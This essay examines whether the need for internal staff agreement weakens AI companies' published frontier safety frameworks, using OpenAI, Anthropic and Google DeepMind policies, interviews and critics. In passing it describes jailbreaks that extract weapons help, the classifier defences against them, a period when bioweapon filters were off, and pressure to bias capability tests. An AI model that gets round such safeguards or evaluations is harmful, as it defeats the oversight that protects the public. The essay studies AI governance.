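# Does the need for internal agreement weaken AI companies' safety policies?

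## What safety frameworks are, and what consensus and status quo mean here

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take before it builds or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The frameworks began as voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *California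 Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Carrying out such a policy takes work from people who did not write it. Engineers build the safeguards, researchers give up time and computing power for tests, and product staff may lose a launch date and the revenue that depended on it. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its safety goals need collaboration, and "in some cases sacrifices", from several parts of the company, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. If those people must accept a policy before it passes, they may bargain to weaken it, but their acceptance may also be what makes it work.

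### One commitment, from threshold to signature

Frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could have found then does not reach the threshold.

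OpenAI runs automated tests before release to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software they have, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. A high score is not conclusive, and the company may order a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of probing by outside experts. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

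If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must keep it under tighter security and may not release it to the public until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To argue that the safeguards do this, staff can show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. They put the evidence and their estimate of the remaining risk into a written report.

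The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

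Almost every step in this chain requires a judgement. Somebody has to decide how much help is "meaningful" and how much leftover risk is acceptable, and those answers can change even if the wording doesn't. OpenAI also asks the Safety Advisory Group, in writing, to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. It isn't written down whether product teams asked for this or the safety staff thought of it themselves.

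### Four ways to decide

Unanimity requires every participant to approve a proposal. Consensus requires only that no important group strongly objects, so a research director who finds a rule annoying but tolerable does not stop it. Much then depends on which groups count as important and how strongly they must object, and companies seldom write this down. Under consultation, groups can give their views but cannot block anything. In an executive decision, one person or a small body decides, with or without advice.

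Real procedures mix these. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's review is consultation and the chief executive's ruling is an executive decision. The group itself does not need consensus, since its chair makes any final call. Anthropic regularly writes Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Staff comment on a draft, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve it. This is consultation followed by unanimity between two people. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The trust is then a veto player, meaning that nothing passes without its agreement.

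Neither company gives its product, research or commercial departments a formal veto, so if consensus shapes these policies, it must do so informally. A chief executive with full authority to impose a rule may still drop it because the head of research would fight it, or because the engineers who had to build the safeguard would do so half-heartedly. A company can depend on buy-in, meaning its staff's willingness to carry out a policy in good faith, without ever holding a vote. An outsider can't tell from the published document whether the chief executive decided alone or first cleared the text with six department heads.

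### The written policy and the working practice

A decision rule that lets many people object tends to preserve the status quo. For a safety framework, the status quo can mean either the existing written policy or how the company currently works, including how often it ships models, how long it tests them, and what staff do out of habit.

A company's practice often differs from its written policy. Anthropic (2026) reported that in its first year under the policy, it finished one round of tests three days later than the required three-month interval, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy lengthened the interval to six months, which brought the text closer to practice.

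A company can also do more than its written policy requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), described voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The same month, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's written policy already left it free to pause in situations that the policy does not cover. Such a pause adds no promise, and until Anthropic puts it in writing, the company can end it as freely as it began it.

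The argument about consensus depends on which status quo people have in mind. Imagine a company whose written policy requires eight weeks of outside testing for any model past a set threshold for biological risk. None of its models has come near the threshold, and it ships a new one every six weeks. The commercial staff propose cutting the test to two weeks, and the safety team objects. Because the company requires consensus, the proposal fails and the eight-week requirement stays. A month later the safety team proposes a similar test for hacking ability, which the next model would have to take. This time the commercial staff block the proposal because the test would break the release schedule. Consensus preserved the status quo both times, which meant keeping an existing safeguard in the first case and preventing a new one in the second.

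Even if consensus favours the status quo, whether policies end up weaker also depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if no agreement is reached. For a proposed change to the policy, the default is usually that the old text stands. For a finished model waiting for approval, companies decide when they write the framework whether the default is to release it or not.

Many companies have made caution the default, at least on paper, so the people who want to release a model have to persuade the others. In METR's survey, nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, though the count predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's framework, for example, bars the release of a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the safeguards are sufficient. If a model reaches the higher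 "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate controls.

An earlier step in the same process can have the opposite default. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that the company assesses as below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. So although a deadlock over whether the safeguards are adequate holds a model back, a deadlock over whether the model is dangerous might let it through, unless the company treats doubt as a reason to act. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest.

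Defaults matter much less where one person, such as a chief executive, can overrule everyone else and settle a deadlock either way. They matter most where several groups can block one another.

### Four measures of strength

One version of a framework can be weaker than another in different respects. The most obvious is where it sets its thresholds, since a rule that applies only to more capable models exempts more models. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a clear example. According to Williams and Freund, the next threshold for automated AI research had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The rewrite raised this considerably, to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold again and admits that it has been hard to define precisely, so a company can move a threshold because it has trouble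 measuring capabilities as well as because it wants more freedom.

A policy can also require more or less once a model has crossed a threshold. In the same rewrite, Anthropic kept its existing protections but no longer committed to security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, and instead listed it as a recommendation for the whole industry.

Promises also vary in firmness. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. The 2026 version includes a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Conditions also weaken a promise, some more than others. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It can do so only if it has rigorously confirmed that this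 has happened, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

The last measure is discretion, or how much the company leaves to its own judgement. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each threshold, but it may also go ahead if it otherwise judges its security adequate. It can release a model past a threshold only if "the appropriate governance function" approves, and it does not identify that body. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. But discretion can also let a company act sooner. OpenAI used its judgement when it acted on doubt alone about Astra, while a company bound to a fixed test score might have had to wait for the score.

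These measures can change independently. In February 2026 Anthropic kept its current safeguards, softened its promises about future ones, and added a requirement to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. There is no agreed way to combine such changes into a single score. A company can also look strong on one measure without limiting what it does in the near term, by making a firm promise about a threshold it expects no model to reach for years.

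### Weaker than what?

A policy is weak only relative to some alternative. To judge whether the need for internal agreement weakened a policy, one would have to compare it with the policy the same company would have adopted at the same moment if its staff had had no power to object. No such document exists. One can compare the policy with its previous version, a competitor's policy, or what independent experts think the risk calls for, but none of these is quite the same comparison.

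Anthropic publishes successive versions of its policy, with marked-up comparisons for several of them, which is more than most industries offer. But the comparisons cover only finished texts, and the drafts that staff rejected or watered down are not public. Proposals that a safety team never wrote because it expected a refusal leave no record at all.

Williams and Freund's verdict on the 2026 rewrite shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They compared it with two other courses open to Anthropic. The company could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused when safeguards fell short, though it believed this would mean falling behind less careful developers. Or it could have kept the promise and escaped it through a clause about competitors' behaviour, which would have tempted it to play down the risk its models added. Williams and Freund preferred what Anthropic did, which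 was to drop the promise, explain why, and add new reporting, partly because they had already thought a real pause unlikely. The new text is plainly less firm than the old one, but the loss is much smaller when measured against what they expected Anthropic to do under the old text.

Neither comparison involves the staff. Anthropic says it made the change because a company that pauses alone gives the lead to developers with weaker protections. Executives could have reached that conclusion whether every department agreed or none did. The published texts would look the same if commercial staff had weakened the promise over months of meetings, or if staff had saved a Risk Report that the executives wanted to cut.

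## The case that needing agreement weakens safety policies

A safety team can draft any rule it likes, but it can't carry out most of them alone. That is the starting point of an argument that the need for agreement makes safety frameworks too weak:

1. The people who draft a framework need other departments to carry it out.
2. Those departments bear much of the cost, in delayed launches, extra work and annoyed customers.
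3. The drafters therefore propose only what those departments will accept.
4. What those departments will accept is less than the risk warrants.
5. So the finished framework falls short of what the risk warrants.

Needing agreement can weaken a safety policy even when everyone acts in good faith. The burdens of safety measures come soon and fall on particular teams, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm don't work for the company. Nick Joseph, then Anthropic's head of training, called the danger "a major externality", meaning harm that falls on outsiders, in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Departments that considered only the effects on themselves, even accurately, would accept too little protection.

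### How agreement can dilute a policy

The most obvious way that needing agreement could weaken a safety policy is that a department objects to a rule and the drafters narrow it. Suppose a draft requires outside experts to attack every new product feature before launch. The product department replies that it ships features every week, so the drafters limit the rule to major releases. This probably happens, but there is no public record of it. In a filmed conversation among its founders that Anthropic published in December 2024, one founder guessed that the safety policy had been through more drafts than any other company document. The founders didn't say which changes other departments had asked for.

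The best-documented internal argument at Anthropic was about loosening the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began pushing for less binding commitments in February 2025 and that the change took him a year. He doesn't say how much of the delay came from colleagues' objections, but he reports a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments.

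Drafters may leave out a rule because they expect someone, such as the head of product, to refuse it. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) described this pressure in an imagined company where ten employees worry about losing control of AI and most of their colleagues don't. The ten have little political capital. They can install safety measures that need few resources and are easy to comply with, but the company will drop any measure that makes somebody else's work harder. So they favour measures that their own team can run from start to finish. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work untouched, which would mean that the ten could get very few useful measures adopted.

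Shlegeris had a rushed and careless developer in mind, and he was writing about safety measures rather than published policies. But Karnofsky reasons similarly about a company he considers careful. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that burdensome rules with modest benefits tie up the safety staff who carry them out and turn people against safety in general. He also expects staff who find a rule unreasonable to follow its wording but ignore its purpose. So at least one leading drafter trims rules with other people's reactions in mind, though he thinks this improves safety.

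Safety researchers can also get into the habit of weakening their own proposals without anyone noticing. One of Anthropic's founders praised the company for "spreading the trade-offs" from its leaders to everyone, so that safety researchers also think about what is practical. A researcher used to considering commercial constraints may write a milder first draft without being asked. Sharing the trade-offs can help safety too, since the founders recalled the head of product, Mike Krieger, giving reasons not to ship a product yet.

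A third way is to keep a demanding sentence but use words that each side can interpret differently. The safety team accepts a promise to prevent "significant" risk because it expects a strict reading, and the product team because it expects a lenient one. They discover the disagreement when there is a model to release, and an executive then has to settle it under a deadline. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, complained that Anthropic's policy relied on words such as "unlikely", "significant" and "substantial", which left a worrying amount of room for interpretation. Joseph accepted the criticism. He said the company often didn't know enough to be more exact, and would lose credibility if it wrote a precise rule that turned out to be wrong and had to be changed.

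Staff at Anthropic interpreted one of its safety standards in two ways. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is one of the company's tiers of safeguards, which rise with a model's capability. It includes protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. According to Karnofsky, some people thought this meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, while others thought such insiders were out of scope. He describes this as confusion, and doesn't suggest that anyone chose the wording to please both groups. The ambiguity also didn't clearly reduce the work Anthropic did. The company put a lot of effort into limiting how much data can leave its systems, although Karnofsky thinks it would probably have met the standard without such measures if insiders were out of scope.

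### Agreeing now and paying later

Drafters can also win agreement by postponing a policy's burdens, and if-then commitments are well suited to this. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that many people doubt models will ever be capable of catastrophe, and so see no point in precautions. An if-then commitment lets these sceptics keep their doubts and still agree that the company should take certain precautions if tests show a model can do some dangerous thing. Joseph called this "a nice way to agree where you can". People who expect the danger next year get a promise, which sceptics can accept because they think the company will never have to act on it.

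Wiblin asked whether sceptics had changed their minds for this reason. Joseph said that some still saw no point in thinking about the subject, but that OpenAI and Google were adopting similar policies, which showed significant buy-in among the large companies. Wiblin then suggested that the design "helps with the internal bargaining", because colleagues with different expectations could all be reasonably satisfied. He went straight on to another question, and Joseph did not respond to the suggestion. It is plausible, but it was an interviewer's guess about how companies work.

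The Anthropic founder responsible for the company's computing power gave a more concrete example, though it concerned outsiders. The founder deals with people who expect AI to progress slowly and who can easily accept the policy because it demands extreme precautions only once models become much more capable.

Postponing expensive precautions may also be a sound way to limit them to dangerous models. Joseph argued that heavy precautions for harmless models would deny people the technology's benefits and make the company look crazy. If the danger arrived in ten years instead of two, the company would have avoided years of needless expense. Anthropic also designed its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, to leave time to prepare. Wiblin worried that this might not be enough, because staff learn how to run safeguards partly by using them every day.

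One way to tell whether a company is targeting its safeguards or evading them is to see what it does when its policy calls for burdensome ones. Anthropic accepted that burden in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections. It had no proof that the risk was high, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

The next tiers went differently. In 2024 Wiblin pointed out that the policy was heading towards a promise to protect model weights from the most capable state-backed hackers, which nobody knew how to do. He predicted strong pressure to loosen the promise when the time came. Joseph answered that the company should pause instead and put all its effort into safety and security.

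Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, says he thought from the start that this level of security was unachievable if AI advanced very quickly. He still thought it was good to begin with a consensus that it was desirable and "figure something out" later. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards and that its 2026 policy no longer mentions them. This is the clearest documented case of people agreeing on a goal because the difficulty of meeting it lay in the future. But Karnofsky was describing a consensus about what AI companies in general should do, and he doesn't say that it helped to win over Anthropic's product or research staff.

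### A policy that everyone finds reasonable

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has spoken about making a safety framework acceptable to staff. In the founders' conversation, she said that Anthropic had just done a big rewrite of its policy's tone because the text felt "overly technocratic, and even a little bit adversarial". She wanted a system that people would want to be part of. She also wanted most if not all employees, whatever their role, to be able to read the policy, find it reasonable and know what to look for if something went wrong. She compared them to factory workers who notice that a seatbelt doesn't connect properly.

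A rule that can stop a launch should probably feel a little adversarial to the people who are launching. But Amodei was talking about how the policy read, and her reason was safety, since staff can't report a breach of a rule they don't understand. A company can rewrite a dense paragraph in plain words without changing any of the policy's thresholds.

However, the policy's substance changed at about the same time. Amodei was probably referring to version 2.0, which Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described as "more flexible and nuanced". Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, thought parts of it were weaker. The new version doubled the time allowed between full rounds of tests and described the required safeguards in more general terms. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions, without strong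 outside auditing. Stein-Perlman doubted the text would do much to restrain a company that didn't take the risks seriously. A point-by-point comparison in the comments on his post was more mixed. The threshold for automated AI research was much higher, but the one for biological and similar weapons had hardly changed, and the ASL-3 security standard was no weaker, though vague in both versions.

Stein-Perlman also changed his mind about one of his criticisms, that the new security standard dropped various specific measures. A commenter agreed that it did, but argued that the new standard was clearer about which attackers the company had to keep out. Stein-Perlman came to accept that nobody yet knew which safeguards would work best, so a promise to use particular ones would waste resources. He still thought a strong version of the more general approach needed outside auditors.

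Stein-Perlman was also unhappy with the founders' conversation. When two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, praised the policy for aligning every team with safety, he replied to each that he would agree if the policy were stronger. He considered it quite insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, especially because Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, and he doubted that it mattered to most staff as much as the founders suggested. He wrote that Daniela Amodei's remarks about tone made him feel bad for reasons he couldn't immediately articulate. He did not claim that the wish to please staff had weakened the policy.

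### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that the people who draft safety policies need help from other departments. Karnofsky lists what it took to stop users from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the live product and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners who offered the models elsewhere used the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Testing also depends on goodwill. Joseph said that it comes down to whether a researcher really tries to draw out a model's abilities, so a half-hearted researcher could make a dangerous model look safe. Other promises, such as publishing a report or appointing an officer, need far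 less cooperation from product teams.

The claim about costs is only partly right, because much of the burden falls on safety and security staff. Joseph said that the tests were fairly cheap to run and that most of the expense was people's time, including whole teams that create and run them. About 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security. Someone from a safety team asked him roughly every week when ASL-3 would arrive, because the team's deadline depended on when a model reached a certain capability.

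A complaint about a burdensome rule may come from the people who care most about safety. In a statement Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic said it was testing less often because the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Testing less often is a concession to the staff who do the work, but it could also make the tests better.

The weakest premise is that drafters propose only what other departments will accept. Karnofsky says the early goals came from abstract views about what would make the risk low, and he assumed companies would push back on anything they couldn't achieve. Yet some goals got through that were nowhere near achievable. This is a guess, but nobody may have objected because the companies wouldn't have to meet those goals for years.

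Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the founders' conversation that staff who don't share the company's safety values run into the policy, and must "get with the program" or it doesn't work out. This is closer to compulsion than to bargaining. A chief executive has reasons to describe the policy that way, but a company can need people's work without needing their consent to the rules, and it can replace those who refuse.

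The premise fits the 2026 rewrite better. When Karnofsky and his colleagues chose the new safety goals, they asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought each goal was doable. Even so, an engineer who says a safeguard can't be built by June is giving information that a drafter would want even if the engineer couldn't block anything. If the engineer could build it by then but would prefer not to, the objection is bargaining, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is.

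Anthropic comes close to saying that its policy falls short of the risk. In its 2026 policy, it recommends that the whole industry do more to keep catastrophic risk reliably low than it promises to do alone, and the July 2026 version still keeps the industry recommendations in their own section. But Anthropic attributes this gap to competition, which has nothing to do with its own departments.

It is also hard to say how much protection the risk warrants. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A product manager who had called the safeguards excessive might have been right, or might have been wrong in a way that nobody could yet demonstrate. Bargaining would do the most harm in the second case.

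### What the critics blame

Among these writers, Shlegeris comes closest to blaming colleagues' resistance, but he was describing an imaginary company. Wiblin thought if-then commitments might make internal bargaining easier, but he didn't say the bargaining weakened the policy. He was more worried about money and competition, and wanted governments or outside auditors to take over. Stein-Perlman criticised the content of the policy and the lack of outside checks.

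Critics of the 2026 rewrite mostly point to competition and broken promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had abandoned commitments that people had relied on, and that its new policy would let it use rivals' behaviour as an excuse for almost anything. He quoted Ruben Bloom, who blamed competitive pressure, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, who said he had never had any faith in the policy.

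Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, thought the old policy was obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and that Anthropic should never have published it. This is nearly the opposite of a complaint about dilution. If he is right, the drafters might have made a more honest promise by listening more closely to the people who would have to keep it.

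## The case that staff agreement makes safety policies stronger

Staff agreement could strengthen a safety policy in two ways. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is pointless will probably build it badly, and an executive will have trouble dropping a safeguard that most of the company believes in. Either could be true without the other. For example, a team might build a filter with great care but not object when management switched it off a year later.

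### How a stricter rule can reduce safety

Karnofsky gives the most detailed version of the argument about carrying out policies. He wants drafters to weigh business goals because he thinks a very burdensome rule with little benefit does damage of its own. He says he doesn't value those goals for their own sake.

Staff who disagree with a rule can undermine it while following it to the letter. For example, a policy might require outside experts to spend forty hours attacking each new model. A manager who takes this seriously will hire people who are good at it and give them proper access, but one who finds it absurd can hire whoever is free that week and still record forty hours.

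Strict rules can also divert effort from more useful work, and Karnofsky worries that this happened with ASL-3 security. Anthropic concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on outgoing data, which make it harder to steal files as large as a model's weights unnoticed. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but that the company may have neglected many small, unglamorous fixes that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

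Burdensome rules may also turn staff against safety in general. Dario Amodei made a similar point in the founders' conversation, saying that a building whose fire alarm goes off every week is unsafe because people will ignore the alarm when there is a fire. Neither he nor Karnofsky gave an example of such a backlash at Anthropic, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky thought this would hurt the company badly and do the public little good, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a rule that staff can't see how to meet can bias the tests that are supposed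 to trigger it. A company could reduce that risk by adopting a milder rule, or by keeping the rule and giving the testing to outsiders who lose nothing when a model fails.

How far to accept Karnofsky's argument depends partly on how much small safety improvements are worth. Suppose one measure removes 2% of the risk and delays a launch by a week, while another removes 30% and delays it by twenty weeks. The first removes more risk per week of delay, and a company that will tolerate only a short delay should choose it and look for others like it. But the company may not find ten such measures, and even ten would remove only about a fifth of the risk.

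Karnofsky can accept this because he thinks small improvements are worth having. He rejects the view that humanity must either adopt far better safety measures than anyone now plans or face almost certain disaster. Someone who held that view would want the twenty-week measure and would see the staff's low tolerance for delay as a problem to overcome.

### The filters against weapons misuse

Karnofsky's main example of a policy that worked is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help that its developer wants it to refuse. This part of ASL-3 was narrowly aimed at stopping people from getting extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which let an attacker extract such help repeatedly, and didn't try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

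The main defence is a set of classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. They use a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and runs further checks to catch attacks that get past the classifiers. When it discovers a new kind of attack, it can generate similar ones and use them to train a better classifier.

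Much of the remaining work was coordination. The filters required work from researchers, engineers, customer and partnership staff, and whoever decided which users Anthropic would exempt. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without a written goal, some would have worked on the problem and others wouldn't have, and the defences would have stayed weak because so many things had to go right.

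He describes several changes that followed from having the goal in writing. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with people from many departments. When teams were unsure what the standard required, they could ask Karnofsky, who advised the officer.

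Holden Karnofsky said that safety policies help to get "a big chaotic company on the same page" in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He added that Anthropic's security team asked for more staff immediately after the company adopted its policy, and got them.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This makes it harder to weaken a safeguard casually, though people can still do it.

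It is less clear that the filters got built because staff believed in them. Karnofsky gives much of the credit to common knowledge. People across the company knew that leadership had publicly declared the goal, and that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. An engineer who knows this has reason to cooperate even without believing that a chatbot could help a terrorist. Karnofsky also expects much of the pressure to meet Anthropic's newer goals to come from embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews. So the filters are at least as good an example of a clear instruction backed by management as of staff agreement.

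Still, Karnofsky argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to write a policy that would work at a company where no one cared about safety, so most of a policy's effect depends on having some people who take it seriously. This is a weaker claim than saying every department must agree, since a few committed people with the chief executive's support might be enough.

He is confident that Anthropic's models would not have resisted jailbreaks as well without something like the company's policy. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, or whether the researchers would otherwise have done something more useful.

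Anthropic's defences also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

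The earlier assessment had not considered these platforms, so this looks more like an oversight than half-hearted work. Even a committed employee can forget about the contractors. But the coordination Karnofsky praises didn't cover every place where people were using the models.

### How hard it would be to break the policy

In their 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Joseph what would stop Anthropic from abandoning its commitments once they became expensive. Joseph answered that the board had formally passed the policy, so anyone who wanted to ignore it would have to win over the board, all of the leadership and then all of the employees. He said he would refuse if somebody told him to train a model in breach of the policy, and that his team of more than forty people would refuse if he gave the order himself.

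He also described a scenario in which someone who wanted to continue training a model asked the team in charge of the policy and was told no. That person could appeal to more senior people, but he expected the same answer at every step. He found it hard to imagine anyone getting an exception on the grounds that a lot of money was at stake.

This argument is most convincing when a company openly breaks its policy. Training a large model takes many people over a long period, and some of them would notice that the company had skipped a required safeguard. Joseph thought that even skirting the edges of the policy would need the same broad support, but that is harder to believe. A few testers could stop testing a little early, or an executive could interpret a vague sentence loosely, without asking many people to do anything they would recognise as wrong.

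Tom Brown, another founder, compared the policy to the US Constitution, which he thought protects the country partly because ordinary people get angry when someone violates it. He called the policy a "holy document" for Anthropic.

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were more interested in incentives. Amodei thought that running into the policy would teach teams to treat safety as a product requirement and plan for it from the start. Olah said the policy aligns every team's incentives with safety, because a lack of progress on safety will hold up the models. Joseph also liked that safety teams were now under the same pressure as product teams, since a launch depended on whether the safety teams succeeded, not just whether they tried.

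Staff don't need to believe strongly in a safety policy to help carry it out. A product manager who cares only about the launch date has a reason to lend the safety team an engineer if the model can't launch without a working filter. But this incentive works only if the manager expects the company to hold the model back until the filter works. The incentive became less certain in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to delay models until its safeguards were ready.

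The 2026 rewrite also shows the limits of staff loyalty. Anthropic changed its policy through the proper procedure, so nobody had to ask Joseph's team to break it. In 2024, Joseph said the company could legitimately amend the policy through the board, for instance if a test turned out to be much too easy. He also said people should lose trust in Anthropic if it made a change that everyone thought was silly and that really added risk. People disagree about whether the rewrite was such a change.

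Many employees seem to have thought of the old policy as binding. One critic who replied to Karnofsky's essay recalled hearing this from Anthropic staff more than a dozen times. If the belief was widespread, it may have slowed the rewrite, but Anthropic still dropped the promise. Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow", an attitude close to the one Brown had admired. Attachment to a policy protects its mistakes as well as its safeguards, and people inside the company can disagree about which parts are mistakes.

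Staff can also use their power against the people who are supposed to enforce safety. Wiblin reminded Joseph of OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had seemed to hold great power over the company. He said that when the board tried to act on its concerns, staff effectively overruled it, perhaps along with investors and the public. He concluded that it is very hard to bind a company if most of its people want to do something else, and that the constraints should come from outside.

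Joseph agreed that these policies can't replace regulation, but thought even good regulation would depend on people who care about doing the work properly. He wanted both, so that each could catch problems the other missed.

### Reasons for doubt

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who work for the company they describe. Amodei, Brown, Olah and Joseph helped found it. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and 80,000 Hours notes that this gives him a large financial stake and means others cannot see him as independent.

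They have an obvious interest in portraying a company where everybody takes safety seriously, so what they admit deserves more weight than what they praise. Karnofsky admits quite a lot, including the pressure on testing and his doubts about whether the filters were worth it. But none of these accounts comes from the staff who answered the complaints about blocked requests or kept the classifiers running, and those staff would know best whether they had agreed with the policy or just obeyed it.

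Another worry is that a "reasonable" safeguard may just be one that places little burden on the company. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and warns that this may not be true of stronger protections. So the main success story involves safeguards whose burden the company could manage, and doesn't show whether staff would support a measure that lost the company a year's lead over a competitor.

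Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, count against the idea that the company adopts only painless ones. It set the classifiers against hacking so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. They therefore block some of customers' harmless and low-risk requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger than for previous models. It would prefer to allow many of the blocked requests. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. Neither decision is strong evidence about staff agreement, because executives could have made both without it.

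Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a more basic objection to judging rules by whether they seem reasonable. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better grounds than they do now, especially when responding to something that is about to happen. He also thinks they should be willing to accept some real disadvantages from following a rule even when they have come to think it is dumb. If staff keep a rule only while they find it reasonable, they may drop it just when a valuable launch gives them a reason to change their minds.

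Belief can also fade as a company grows. When Joseph predicted that his team would refuse an improper order, he described Anthropic as fairly small but growing rapidly. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 the company had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and that Dario Amodei was talking about how hard it was to balance its mission against the pressure to survive. Another Fortune article described new offices in Paris and Tokyo, with more planned in Munich, Seoul and Bengaluru, and listed the internal strains of rapid growth among the threats to the company.

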